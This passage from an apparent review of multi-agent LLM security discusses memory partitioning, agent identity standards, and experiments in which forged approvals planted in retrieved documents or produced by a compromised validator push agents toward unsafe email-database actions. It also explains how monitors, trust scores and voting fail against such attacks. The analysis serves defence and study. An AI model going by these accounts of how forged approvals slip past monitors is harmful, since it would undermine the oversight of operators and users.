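Cai and colleagues also propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments, so that a sub-agent inherits only what its role requires. A shared log would record when the parent withdraws a segment, and sub-agents would check the log before relying on their copies. This would help when planted text survives in a sub-agent after the parent has deleted it, provided that someone has identified the hostile segment. Cai and colleagues leave the labelling for future work. They explain how each measure would, in theory, have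 stopped their own attacks, but report no measurements of how well it works or how much ordinary work it would block. Fixed permissions in particular could be inconvenient, because a sub-agent couldn't get another tool if it needed one halfway through a task.

### What identity standards supply

Agents from different companies have no common owner to identify them and set their permissions, so they need shared standards. The main standard for messages between agents, A2A, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises tasks, their results, messages, and the cards that describe agents. Agents can sign their cards so that others can confirm which domain a card came from. Each agent must check that a caller has access to a task before revealing or changing it. An agent can also pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can pass up the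 chain of agents until it reaches a person.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the A2A standard doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A request also has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. A policy that allowed an agent to restart a server but not delete it would therefore have no fixed term to check. AGNTCY has outlined approvals tied to a single task but doesn't yet issue them. The project has an interest in highlighting these gaps because it has its own identity service, but it quotes passages in which the A2A specification leaves these matters to others.

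Many web services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. One extension, token exchange, can record a chain of programs acting for one another and restrict who may act for whom. Muruaga notes that token exchange doesn't work out narrower permissions at each step, forbid combinations of actions or account for what an agent has already done.

Official work specifically on agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft. On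 its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still calls the project "potential" and asks for comments. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, has a July draft on authentication and authorization for agents, but it is only a working document.

Even complete standards of this kind would establish only who an agent is and what it may do. As with signed memory entries and LLM Tagging, a valid signature on the mail agent's report would show who sent it but not whether it was true.

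### When the reviewing agent is compromised

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much signatures and permissions each contribute to security. In the system tested, a researcher agent gathers material, a validator decides whether to approve an action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. A fixed program passes the task from one to the next. The executor can require a signed, single-use token for the task, and can also check the action against a separate policy. The researchers ran 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones three times each.

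In one attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and held the signing key. Every unsafe action went through without protection, but none did when the token and the policy check were used together. They then tried each protection separately in a single run. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could produce valid signatures. A token would presumably stop an attacker who didn't have the key, but the researchers didn't test this.

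The policy's perfect record is little help in judging how hard it is to write a good policy. In the main tests, the policy was a copy of the labels that the researchers used to score the results. A handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels did just as well, but the same researchers had written both the list and the tasks, and a real company would have to cover far more than 13 types of action.

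The other attack put a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. No unsafe action went through, even without the token and the policy check, because the validator flagged the forged approval as suspicious. With the protections on, however, the forged approval also led the validator to reject 49.1 per cent of the safe tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded about half the time.

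### Checking the messages themselves

To reduce these rejections, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, between the researcher agent and the validator. The Observer looked for and removed claims that someone had already approved or verified the task. It caught 97.2 per cent of the forged approvals, and the share of safe tasks that the validator rejected fell to 7.4 per cent.

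The Observer also weakened security slightly. The validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2 per cent), up from none. The Observer had removed the forged claim, which was the sign that something was wrong. The policy check stopped all three tasks, but a system that relied on the validator alone would have carried them out.

The attack was easy to detect, because the forged approval was explicit and the Observer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of claim. The honest documents apparently contained no real approvals, so the test doesn't show whether the Observer would have deleted those too. The Observer looks only for claims about approval, not for false facts. It runs on the same model as the validator, so subtler wording that fooled one might well fool the other.

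Other monitors examine the pattern of messages across the whole system. G-Safeguard, a design from 2025, uses a graph neural network (a model that learns from connected data) to find agents whose messages look anomalous, then cuts their links to the others. This approach seems best suited to a system in which only one agent has gone wrong. If several agents have read the same forged record, they will agree, and the one agent that read the genuine record will look anomalous, so cutting its links would remove the correct answer. Even without an attack, a false alarm deprives the system of a healthy agent's work.

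A harness could also give each agent a trust score based on its record. Suppose the score is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

where $n$ is the number of reports that someone has checked and $s$ is the number that were correct. An agent with 98 correct reports out of 98 has a score of 0.99. If its next report repeats a forged record, the report arrives with that score of 0.99. Even after someone discovers the error, the score falls only to 0.98. Such a score can identify an agent that is often wrong, but it gives little warning of a rare attack on a reliable one. A single score can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack, as Wang and Mannby's comparison of models showed.

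### Votes and second readings

Another option is to give several agents the same question and take the majority's answer. If three agents each have a 10 per cent chance of error and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Using three agents takes roughly three times as many model calls. Voting would also have helped against the lone dangerous sub-agent in Mao and colleagues' experiment, as long as the three honest ones agreed on an answer.

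Errors are often not independent, though. Let $q$ be the chance that a shared cause, such as a forged document, leads all three agents to the same wrong answer. Let $p$ be each agent's chance of error when that doesn't happen. If agents that err always give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

$$q + (1-q)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

If each agent is still wrong 10 per cent of the time but half of its errors come from a shared cause, then $q = 0.05$, $p \approx 0.053$, and the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. Adding voters could bring this close to 5 per cent but never below it. If every error has a shared cause, the vote is no better than a single agent.

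Agents that run on the same model probably share many of its weaknesses, so using a mixture of models should help, though much less when they all read the same poisoned source. Wang and Mannby's correction notice without visible flaws fooled both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time, so a vote between these models would nearly always have confirmed the forged answer.

An orchestrator can also check the source itself instead of relying on a sub-agent's report. This worked well in Wang and Mannby's tests when the forgery had flaws that the sub-agent had missed. But the orchestrator then has to read the material it had delegated, which undoes some of the benefit of delegation. If that material contains hostile instructions, they now reach the agent with the most permissions. It would be safer to give the source and the sub-agent's claim to a separate agent that has no tools and can answer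 only whether they match.

Checking a sub-agent's report against its source shows only whether the sub-agent reported the source correctly. If a supplier's email gives a false account number, a second reading of the email will find the same number. To catch the fraud, someone has to compare the account number with a record that the attacker couldn't have written, or call the supplier on a phone number that the company already had.
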